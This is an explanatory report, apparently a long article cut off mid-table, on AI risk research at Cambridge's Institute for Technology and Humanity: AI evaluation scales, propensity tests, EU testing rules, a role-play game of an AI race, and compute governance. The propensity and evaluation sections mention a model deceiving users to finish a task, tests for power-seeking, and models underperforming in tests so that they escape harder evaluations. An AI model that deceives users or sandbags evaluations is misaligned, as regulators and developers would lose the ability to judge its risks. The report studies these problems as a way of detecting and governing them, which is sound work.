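# AI risk and safety research at Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity

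## The institute and the AI risk research it took in

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) is a research and teaching institute at the University of Cambridge. It opened in November 2023 to bring together three existing research centres. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) mainly develops AI technology, such as software that lets paralysed people type with their eyes.

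AI risk is only part of the institute's work. At its launch, researchers were also studying the lessons of Covid-19 and how volcanoes could affect global communications. The AI risk research came from two of its centres, CSER and CFI. Since then, people at the two centres have helped to devise general scales for AI evaluation and to write a report on governing compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems). Three CFI academics have also joined the European Union's Scientific Panel on general-purpose AI.

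### CSER and CFI before 2023

Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. They wanted it to study extinction-level threats from present or future technology. Its first executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose doctorate is in genome evolution. According to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, from the university's Centre for Science and Policy, he worked on setting up CSER in 2013–2015 and led its major research projects in 2015–2020. AI was never CSER's only subject, and the centre's progress report from about the start of 2020 listed it beside biological risks, environmental risks and the general management of extreme technological risk.

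CFI began as a proposal written at CSER. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", and in December 2015 it announced £10 million over ten years for a Cambridge centre on the future of AI. Price became the director. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, described a stand-alone centre that would work closely with CSER but have "a broader remit than CSER's focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence" (AI far more intelligent than any human). The remit included nearer-term problems such as lethal autonomous weapons. The plan also included about ten new postdoctoral posts and partner groups ("spokes") under Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. According to Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*,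 the centre opened in October 2016 and was running ten projects when he wrote.

CSER and CFI shared a founder and an organiser, and their subjects overlapped. CSER studied AI as one of several possible causes of catastrophe, while CFI studied only AI, with catastrophe as one question among others. Researchers interested in extreme AI risk could reasonably work at either centre, and some held posts at both.

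Research in those years included policy reports and attempts to measure and anticipate progress in AI. Haydn Belfield of CSER co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on forecasting and preventing harmful uses of the technology, which his author profile, The Conversation's *Haydn Belfield*, lists among his main work. In 2020 Belfield, Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh joined colleagues from several institutions to write a report on verifiable claims, meaning claims about AI development that outsiders can check. According to an entry from that year in AI:FAR's *Research themes*, the report set out technical and institutional mechanisms for putting ethical principles into practice. Also in 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed "canaries", milestones that would give early warning of transformative progress, and José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues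 matched known safety problems to the AI techniques that cause them. The philosopher Stephen Cave of CFI also had some influence on government. In a testimonial in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, a British civil servant, Cora Govett, credited him with having "heavily shaped" the early programme of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. Universities collect such testimonials to show their impact, so they tend to be favourable, but Govett worked on the policy and gave her name.

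### A common roof

The university launched the institute on 21 November 2023, with Cave as director. According to the University of Cambridge's launch story, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the institute brought the three centres together "under one banner" within the School of Arts and Humanities. Anna Korhonen, CHIA's director, said the practical benefit was that people who build AI would now work alongside people who study its consequences.

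The Institute for Technology and Humanity brought three centres together without merging them. In its notice, the institute offered them a home "as they continue work in their respective areas" and "a useful umbrella structure" for combining their strengths and starting joint projects. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI told its readers that it had "moved homes". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) described itself as "one of the founding centres" in *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023). Nobody announced that a centre would close or that the centres would share a research agenda, and in September 2026 the institute's home page still listed all three by name, with separate remits.

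But the launch story also mentioned "integrating" the centres, and Dorian Peters, then an associate director of CFI, hoped to integrate them further. Administratively, this has largely happened. The centres share an address in Mill Lane, an institute manager and a staff directory, and the university advertises CFI jobs under the institute's name. When six academics joined in 2025, the Institute for Technology and Humanity welcomed them in a single announcement, though it assigned each of them to a particular centre. The institute is therefore an administrative unit with three research centres inside it. AI risk research belongs to the centres, and mostly to two programmes, with no institute-wide programme covering it.

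### AI:FAR and Kinds of Intelligence

AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) and Kinds of Intelligence are two of the five research programmes at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). AI:FAR, which is joint with CSER, covers the long-term and extreme effects of AI. Kinds of Intelligence is CFI's own programme and covers what intelligence is and how to test for it.

On its undated home page, AI:FAR asks "how might developments in AI have long-lasting or extreme impacts on society?" It also aims to find interventions that would do good across many possible futures, and to work with governments and industry to get them adopted. The programme's website mixes old and new text. On the page of research themes, the items under "recent work" date from 2020 and deal largely with Covid-19, benchmarks and responsible innovation. An undated passage above them describes a programme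 "now heavily focused" on the impacts, evaluation and governance of powerful general-purpose AI and of the companies and other actors developing it. The *Futures and foresight* page is more recent, since its reading list includes a 2024 paper on simulated AI races. Its introduction discusses AI systems that can help with AI research itself, which could speed up everything else. The methods on that page include technology forecasting and scenario exercises, and one project studies the effects of AI below human-level intelligence.

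Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the programme. He was also CSER's acting director from 2021 to 2023. When his successor arrived, he was to stay at CSER and concentrate on AI governance and safety, according to the centre's *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*. By May 2026 his staff post was at CFI. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* directory listed him as a CFI associate director and programme director, while the Centre for Science and Policy lists him as a research affiliate of CSER. The programme is still formally joint, but its director now works from CFI. His profile there also lists projects on AI governance with research leaders in China, and advice to the British government up to ministerial level.

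The Kinds of Intelligence programme addresses risk less directly. Intelligence is hard to define, and forecasting what AI will do depends on some account of what it can do now, so the programme studies machines together with humans and other animals. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence* states the aim as mapping "the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or hybrid, so that people can better predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) and better judge its risks. Psychologists who study animals have long had to infer abilities from behaviour because they cannot question their subjects, and the programme applies that experience to AI. For example, RECOG-AI, which ran from 2021 to 2023 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out to build a framework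 and benchmarks for measuring the capabilities of AI systems. A later two-year project has been developing a benchmark for AI agents on real data science tasks. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Research Assistant (Fixed Term)*, an advertisement for a post on that project, gave an end date of 30 September 2026.

The co-directors are Henry Shevlin, a philosopher, and John Burden, a computer scientist who worked across both centres. In February 2026, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *John Burden* profile still listed him as programme co-director and as holding a research post at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's own *John Burden* page lists him as a former member, and CSER is the better authority on its own staff. Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from Valencia, co-leads the programme's CAPAIBLE Lab, according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Professor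 José Hernández-Orallo*, and is CFI's director of research, according to his own web page, *José Hernández-Orallo*. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, an assistant research professor, also works on AI evaluation at CFI.

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, hired Shevlin as a philosopher from May 2026, and he kept a part-time teaching and research role at CFI (Varsity, *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*). *Henry Shevlin CV* (Shevlin, 2026) listed both posts as current in June. His work at the company concerns machine minds and human–AI relationships rather than model testing, but he still works for an AI developer while holding a senior post at a centre that evaluates AI. This matters when reading the programme's work on commercial models. CFI's description of Kinds of Intelligence had already named Google DeepMind as an industry partner before the company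 hired him.

### Leaders, departures and money

In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* directory listed Korhonen as co-director with Cave, who had previously run the institute alone. She also remained director of CHIA.

CSER's leadership has changed twice since early 2023. The historian Matthew Connelly arrived from Columbia University in July 2023, and S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, replaced him in March 2025. Amadae works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's profile *Sonja Amadae* includes a study of machine learning and nuclear weapons that she wrote with Avin, who is still at CSER as an assistant research professor. Alexandru Marcoci, who arrived in 2025, is an assistant professor there and focuses on AI and its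 effects on social and democratic institutions.

Rachel Adams is CFI's executive director and Cave is its academic director. Adams founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fair and inclusive approaches to governing AI. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's announcement of her appointment, *Dr Rachel Adams*, is undated and gives no end date for her term. The institute's earlier advertisement for the post, *Research Professor and Executive Director*, offered temporary cover at three days a week for one year from 1 January 2026, while Cave served as co-director of the institute. If Adams took the post on those terms, her appointment ends at the end of December 2026.

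Departures are harder to confirm than appointments. The clearest case among the AI risk researchers is Whittlestone, formerly deputy director of AI:FAR, who became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to the think tank's announcement as reproduced by Longterm Wiki. CFI dates her CFI fellowship to 2018–2021, so she left before the institute opened. The Institute for Technology and Humanity describes Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto as former CFI members and names both among the experts on the EU panel. The institute's directory is an unreliable guide to who else has left. Its May 2026 list of academic staff omits Shevlin, who still held his CFI post the following month.

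Much of the known funding has been for a fixed term or a single project. Counted from CFI's opening, the ten-year Leverhulme grant runs to October 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2015 that the centre would try to add longer-lasting funding to the grant, and in September 2026 the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* was appealing to philanthropic donors and companies for support. The appeal mentions spokes only at Imperial and Berkeley, not at Oxford. CSER has received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The think tank's *University of Cambridge* grant entry is for $1 million. In it, CSER says the think tank's support paid for a full five-year director's post, without which it could not have recruited Connelly.

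### Training

Students can take an MPhil, a master's degree, in Global Risk and Resilience. CSER's two recent assistant professors, Marcoci and the epidemiologist Charlotte Hammer, hold their posts in that field. CFI's teaching is older and focuses more on ethics. Its master's course in AI Ethics and Society was entering its fourth year when the institute opened, and had students from technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service. The centre had also just added an MPhil in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms. Hernández-Orallo has also founded a separate training programme in AI evaluation.

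CFI is also a partner of the ERA fellowship, which is run by its own organisation for early-career researchers who want to work on AI safety or governance. Fellows do a research project in Cambridge with help from a mentor and research managers. In 2025 ERA listed CFI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as its partners and emphasised technical governance. It reported that former fellows were leading work at the research organisation RAND and at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

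## Measuring what AI systems can do

Developers usually sum up an AI model's abilities as a percentage on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. John Burden, who co-directs the Kinds of Intelligence programme, considers this way of testing dangerously flawed. Burden argued in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) that people evaluate a system to predict how it will behave in use, and that an average score is a weak basis for prediction. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test, but if the questions were trivially easy, neither may be much good. The average also hides which questions a system gets wrong. Burden imagined a chess program that can beat a world champion but loses to an amateur. Its overall win rate might look excellent, but wouldn't help anyone predict or explain that loss.

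General-purpose models make the problem worse, because users can combine tasks in ways no tester has tried, such as solving an equation through a Latin poem. A tester needs exponentially more questions to keep the same coverage as the number of ways tasks can vary grows. Burden is concerned about safety as much as usefulness. Developers may change a model's training to remove a dangerous behaviour, then wrongly conclude from a poor test that the change worked.

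Burden instead favours capability-oriented evaluation, which means inferring the properties of a system that cause it to succeed or fail. For a program that finds its way through mazes, the tester could report the largest maze it can reliably solve rather than the percentage it solved. That figure stays the same if someone adds a hundred small mazes to the test, and it gives some idea of how the program will do in a new maze. However, the tester must first work out what makes one task harder than another. Size is an obvious measure for mazes, but there is no equally obvious one for reasoning or social understanding.

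### From animal tests to predictable AI

Psychologists who design tests for animals and small children know how easily a test can mislead. Burden points out that a dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test, partly because it cannot read. A good test requires a lot of the ability under study and little of anything else. In the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists give to young children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally now has a false belief will say that Sally will look in the basket. Answering takes no arithmetic and very little general knowledge.

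The DARPA-funded RECOG-AI project applied this approach to AI systems. In 2022 Hernández-Orallo, Burden and colleagues published a paper on finding the features of individual test questions that matter for measuring capabilities, and Burden led a 2023 preprint on inferring capabilities from task performance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 preprint by Lexin Zhou and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2026, argues that being able to anticipate whether a system will perform well and safely should take priority over raising its performance. People could use such predictions to mark out a safe operating area, a range of tasks for which they can rely on the system.

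### Scoring tasks and models on the same scales

The earlier capability work depended on experts to build a cognitive model for each kind of test and label the questions by hand. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced most of that labour with written scoring guides and a language model that applies them. The study is also known as ADeLe, from "annotated demand levels".

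The scoring guides, or rubrics, define 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover broad areas of knowledge. The remaining two measure what makes a question harder without calling for more of any ability. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume is the amount of work, as when an examiner sets ten easy additions and gives a mark only if all ten are right. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues trace the general abilities to research on human intelligence, animal cognition and AI.

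Each scale runs from 0 (not needed for the task) to 5+, with a description and three examples for every level. The Sally–Anne test might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make levels comparable across scales, the researchers used the rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(*l* − 1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*, which is one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. They have not yet checked the rule against real populations.

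GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each question received a demand level on all 18 scales, making 289,944 scores in total. Each also received a separate number, from 0 to 100, for how hard the answer is to guess.

Next the researchers tested 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against demand, one scale at a time. Because a question can be hard for several reasons, they limited the other demands at each level. For level 3 of logical reasoning, for instance, they used only questions whose other demands were at level 3 or below. They fitted a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that falls from likely success to likely failure as demand rises.

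A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with an ability of 4 should solve about half the questions at level 4 and more of those at level 3. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the level 5 questions would have lowered the percentage to below 40 but left the ability at 4.3.

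In an invented example, a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2.5 in natural science. Its chance of success at demand *d* is 1 / (1 + e^(1.5(*d* − *a*))), where *a* is its ability on that scale. A chemistry problem demands level 3 in logic and level 4 in science. The science curve applies because science is the higher demand, and that curve is based on questions whose other demands were no higher than their science demand. The expected success rate is 1 / (1 + e^2.25), or about 10%. The model has enough logical ability, so if a teacher rewrote the problem to need only level 1 science, the logic curve would apply and the expected rate would rise to about 82%.

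For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model instead of reading chances off the curves. Each predictor was a random forest (a statistical method that combines many decision trees), trained on the 19 numbers attached to each question and on whether the model had answered correctly. It could then estimate the model's chance of success on a new question without running the model.

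The researchers report two measures of how well this worked. AUROC is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual rate. The averages across the 15 models were:

| What the predictor had to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
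|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The researchers also trained a predictor by fine-tuning a small language model on the text of the questions. It matched the random forest's AUROC on familiar tasks and came close on new ones (0.79 against 0.81), but fell further behind on new benchmarks. It also took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the random forest took about four seconds on a laptop chip. In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's co-authors accepts that the AUROC gain is modest and puts more weight on the better calibration. That is reasonable for safety purposes, because someone deciding whether to let a model handle a task needs to know whether tasks given a 90% chance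 of success do succeed about 90% of the time.

The published summaries are less careful. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and says the method predicts performance on new tasks. The matching figure in the *Nature* paper is an AUROC of 0.88, which is not the share of predictions that were right. That figure is for GPT-4o, the most predictable of the 15 models, on familiar tasks.

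### What common benchmarks measure

Zhou and colleagues also used the demand scores to compare what a benchmark's designers said it measured with what its questions require. Their two conditions were that the questions should cover a wide range of demand on the intended ability (a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and demand little of anything else (a mean below 2). None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both.

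For example, TimeQA was designed to test reasoning about the timing of events, but only its demand for everyday knowledge varied enough to meet the first condition. MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations, mostly tested whether a model could pick out the right details from a long text. A set of civil service examination questions was meant to test logical reasoning but was instead sensitive to knowledge of the applied and social sciences. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, and stricter or looser ones would change which benchmarks failed. But because such mismatches are so common, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence about reasoning until someone has examined the questions.

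This helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. One model in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the harder version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while the harder olympiad problems require around 4 and sometimes 5. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents this as the end of a long-running debate. The finding resolves the part of the debate that rests on conflicting scores. However, the scales measure success at tasks that need reasoning, so they cannot resolve objections to how a model reaches its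 answers.

In the 15 ability profiles, larger models knew more. Models trained to work through a problem step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at logic and mathematics, and at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. Extra size made little difference between the two largest models in the Llama and DeepSeek families.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The study used GPT-4o to score the demands, help weed out faulty questions, and mark the answers together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so its mistakes could affect the results at more than one point. To check the demand scores, five authors scored a sample of 900 by hand, with three people on each, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus was 0.86 on average and 0.75 on the worst scale, on an index where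 anything above 0.7 generally counts as good. When DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, did the scoring instead, agreement was 0.83, and its scores predicted success about as well as GPT-4o's.

So the results do not depend on the quirks of one language model. The predictor's success on new tasks also supports the scores, since random labels would have been useless there. But the human scorers were all authors of the paper, so their agreement does not show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. They also reported that some questions were beyond their expertise. This weakens the check at the top of the scales, where it would matter most for testing dangerous abilities.

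The newest models tested date from around the start of 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. Even in this older group, the best models had a fair chance of success at level 5, and the benchmarks contained few questions that hard. Ability estimates above 5 therefore come from extending the curve beyond the data. They also depend on the researchers' choice to fix every curve to zero success at level 20 and give that point half of the total weight in the fit.

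Zhou and colleagues reply that the scales have no upper limit. Adding questions at level 7 or 8 would barely change an older model's scores, because the model would fail nearly all of them, so people could compare systems across many years. This is an advantage over benchmarks that become useless once models score near 100%. But it is a promise about future versions, and the published profiles describe an earlier generation of models.

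The questions are also limited to text, with short answers that a language model can mark. The researchers left out images, robotics and navigation, and they did not test agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Many of the worst risks would come from agents. The co-author's post lists planned additions, including planning, self-control, higher levels and calibration against human populations. The co-author also concedes that the method assumes human concepts of ability are enough, so these scales could miss a quite alien ability in a superhuman system.

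### What a system tends to do

Two models with the same abilities can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Perhaps only one deceives its users when that helps it finish a task, and the 18 scales would not show this difference. Researchers call such tendencies propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues including Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, tried to measure them with similar tools.

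The mathematics has to change, because more of a propensity is not always better. Consider a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500. Success therefore depends on falling within an "ideal band". If θ is the system's propensity and the band runs from *l* to *u*, the model gives

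P(success) = *A* · σ(*s*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*s*(*u* − θ)),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), *s* sets how steep the sides are, and *A* makes the curve peak at 1. With no upper limit to the band, the formula turns back into the ordinary S-shaped curve for abilities.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on 12 models and four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism (answering confidently on matters one knows nothing about). They instructed each model to show a propensity at seven strengths, from −3 to +3, and estimated the propensity from its answers to about 250 easy multiple-choice questions. In most cases the estimate followed the instruction closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more, but one model barely responded to instructions to be more or less introverted. Without any instruction, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion,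 which is strongly risk-seeking.

This shows that the scale can detect a tendency that someone has deliberately given a model. Finding one that a model has acquired in training and does not openly display is harder, and is the problem that matters for safety. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding propensities to the ability scales made no significant difference to predictions for familiar material and raised AUROC by only 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents and in social settings, which they left for later work.

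An OpenAI grant to a CFI programme supports Hernández-Orallo's research, according to the paper's acknowledgements. OpenAI made two of the models in this study and six of the 15 in the *Nature* study. The *Nature* team has published its results for each question, so outsiders can check them.

A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to 28 propensities, including the need for power and Machiavellianism. Romero and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 8,376 test questions, each with an intended range of propensity that should lead to the right answer. GPT-5.1 then judged the range for each question without seeing the intended one. It matched the intended range exactly on 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. That is a fair start on a seven-level scale, but many questions are evidently worded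 too loosely to fix the range precisely. The exercise tested only the questions and did not estimate any AI system's propensities.

### What to test for, and how much testing to require

Abilities and propensities are properties of a system considered alone. In August 2026, Hernández-Orallo, Cave and five colleagues argued in *Science* that considering systems only in isolation gives too narrow a view of progress in AI. Their article, "The next Turing tests", followed a conference of almost the same name that CFI and King's College, Cambridge, held in October 2025. Several of the seven had helped to organise it, according to King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests*. The original Turing test, from 1950, was whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Researchers stopped using it as a formal benchmark years ago, but Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues argue that likeness to humans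 still shapes discussion of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) proposes judging AI from three standpoints: diversity, partnership and systemicity. Diversity means asking whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, rather than ranking all systems by how close they are to human level. Partnership concerns how working with AI affects people over time, including whether they become more creative or lose skills. Systemicity concerns the effects on society as a whole, beyond the benefit to one user.

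Ability profiles already suit the first of these aims. The other two would need quite different evidence, such as studies that follow users for years, and effects on a whole society are hard to trace to one system. The article proposes a direction for research but does not supply the tests.

A more immediate question for a regulator is how much testing it can fairly demand. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate them for systemic risks, the large-scale risks that come from such models. EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) worked out what that would mean for model testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Staff of the European Commission's AI Office led the work, and Hernández-Orallo was one of 22 authors.

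Mougan and colleagues apply three legal conditions to evaluations. An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, which depends on whether it is realistic, can detect changes in a model's performance, is relevant to the specific risk, and follows sound measurement practice. It is necessary if no other evaluation would be at least as informative with less burden on the provider, in money, time or access to sensitive parts of the model. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information gained. There is no agreed way yet to measure either the burden or the information gained, so they ask researchers who design evaluations to record both the burden and the effectiveness.

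They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only when the results call for it. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source software. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. If the model succeeds, or other signs of risk appear, the regulator could move on to BountyBench, which is closer to security experts' working conditions. CyberGym covers even more vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most to run.

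This saves effort, but it relies heavily on interpreting an early failure correctly. If testers prompt a model badly, or if it tends to underperform in tests, it could fail the easier evaluation and never face the harder ones. Mougan and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring failures to be convincing and unambiguous, and by continuing to test until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

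## Studying AI races, governance and catastrophic risk

AI:FAR, the joint CFI and CSER programme, studies what companies and governments will do with AI models, which even a perfect test of a model would not reveal. Its researchers first explore possible futures by forecasting technical progress, following wider social trends and running scenario exercises. They also clarify the terms people use to discuss AI's effects, which AI:FAR calls conceptual analysis. They then look for rules or institutions that could lead to a better outcome.

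Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone distinguished transformative AI, which would change society about as much as electricity did, from radically transformative AI, which would change it about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Haydn Belfield and Shin Shin Hua examined the tension between competition law and cooperation among AI developers. An agreement between companies to slow down for safety may look like a cartel to a competition authority. CSER lists their paper among the programme's notable work.

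The programme has also become more urgent. An older page from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, on which the newest papers listed are from 2021, described many of AI's most transformative effects as "decades in the future". AI:FAR now expects future possibilities could become pressing problems quite quickly.

### A role-play of the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Shahar Avin of CSER tried out an early version in 2017 with two researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then developed it with James Fox and Gruetzemacher. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) sets out what the three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

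Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The other 38 were for existing groups, including think tanks and charities (7), university courses (7), student groups (6), AI companies (4) and insurers (2). These group games usually had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten of all 43 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance.

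Each game had four teams. Two played governments, such as the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covered two years. In a turn, a team could take two policy actions of its own invention, such as proposing a treaty or poaching a rival's researchers. It also divided its research effort among projects on a map of future AI technologies, with radically transformative AI at the top. Teams chose their moves without seeing anyone else's, and could keep them secret. The facilitator then decided what happened, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for budget, soft power, hard power and cyber power.

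In a hypothetical turn, the Alphabet team publicly offers to fund safety research while secretly working on a more powerful system. The Chinese government team uses one of its actions to hack Alphabet. The facilitator compares the two teams' cyber power, rolls the dice, and privately tells the Chinese team what it has stolen.

Some patterns recurred. When companies published their research, they almost always ended up racing one another. Governments mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared, such as disinformation, while the companies moved on to automating jobs. The Chinese government and its company played almost as a single team. American companies wanted something in return for helping the US government, such as lighter regulation, and more often acted without its knowledge.

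In the last turns of quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A team with weak research but strong hackers could also steal a rival's work at the last moment. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize the factories of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team cheated.

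No team delayed the release of radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Ignorance of AI safety is unlikely to explain this, since many of the players came from backgrounds where people discuss it. Games went better when states built trust early and agreed on ways to check compliance, or when players paused development before reaching the top level.

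Often more than one team reached that level on the final turn. The facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each system, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the ending. If each system had an independent 70% chance of being safe, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all were safe would be 70% with one system, 49% with two and 34% with three. Nobody knows the real number, but the risk grows with the number of developers whatever the starting figure.

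The rest of the game can likewise suggest how a race might go wrong, but not how likely that is. Some results follow directly from the rules. The designers made companies outpace governments unless governments acted early, and they deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be. (Real progress turned out closer to the game than to their forecasts.) Most players came from Europe or North America, so the careful, predictable China in many games largely reflects Western ideas of China. If war over Taiwan breaks out in a third of games, that shows only how these players behaved under these rules.

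The same three people, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, also designed the game, ran it, designed the study, analysed the results and wrote the paper. They had discussed their observations with each other for years. Facilitators filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. To limit bias, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, asked each of the three to list lessons separately before they grouped the answers together. Avin facilitated 20 games, more than either of the others. Gruetzemacher works at Wichita State University and is a CSER research affiliate.

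### Chips as a point of control

Teams fought over chips because they could not build advanced AI without them, and regulators could use the same dependence. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Belfield, then at CFI, was one of three corresponding authors, with Girish Sastry of OpenAI and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He was also one of the eight who contributed most to the report's direction and content. Avin was a co-author, but the report does not specify his contribution. The report had nineteen authors, according to CSER's *What role can “compute” play in AI governance?*, and five of them worked at OpenAI, which rules on compute would affect.

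Compute has several useful properties. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and measure their speed.

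The last property is a concentrated supply chain. When the report appeared, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. A government that wants to control chips therefore has to deal with only a few companies.

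Rules on how people use finished models would still be necessary, but Sastry and colleagues doubt these rules would be enough for the worst risks. A finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run, and thieves can copy it. Training is much harder to hide, but a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing, and some data centres could be underground.

The report describes twelve possible measures. Some would give regulators a better view of who is building what, for instance by making cloud companies identify their largest customers. Others would change who gets compute, by subsidising beneficial projects, slowing the general pace of progress or pooling resources in a joint international project. The rest would enforce rules directly. Four of the more ambitious proposals were:

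| Proposal | How it would work | Admitted danger |
|---|---|---|
| International chip registry | Makers and sellers report every transfer of an AI chip | Oppressive governments could misuse the records |
| Limits on networking | Chips communicate at full speed only within an approved group, too small for a large training run | Harmless work could suffer too |
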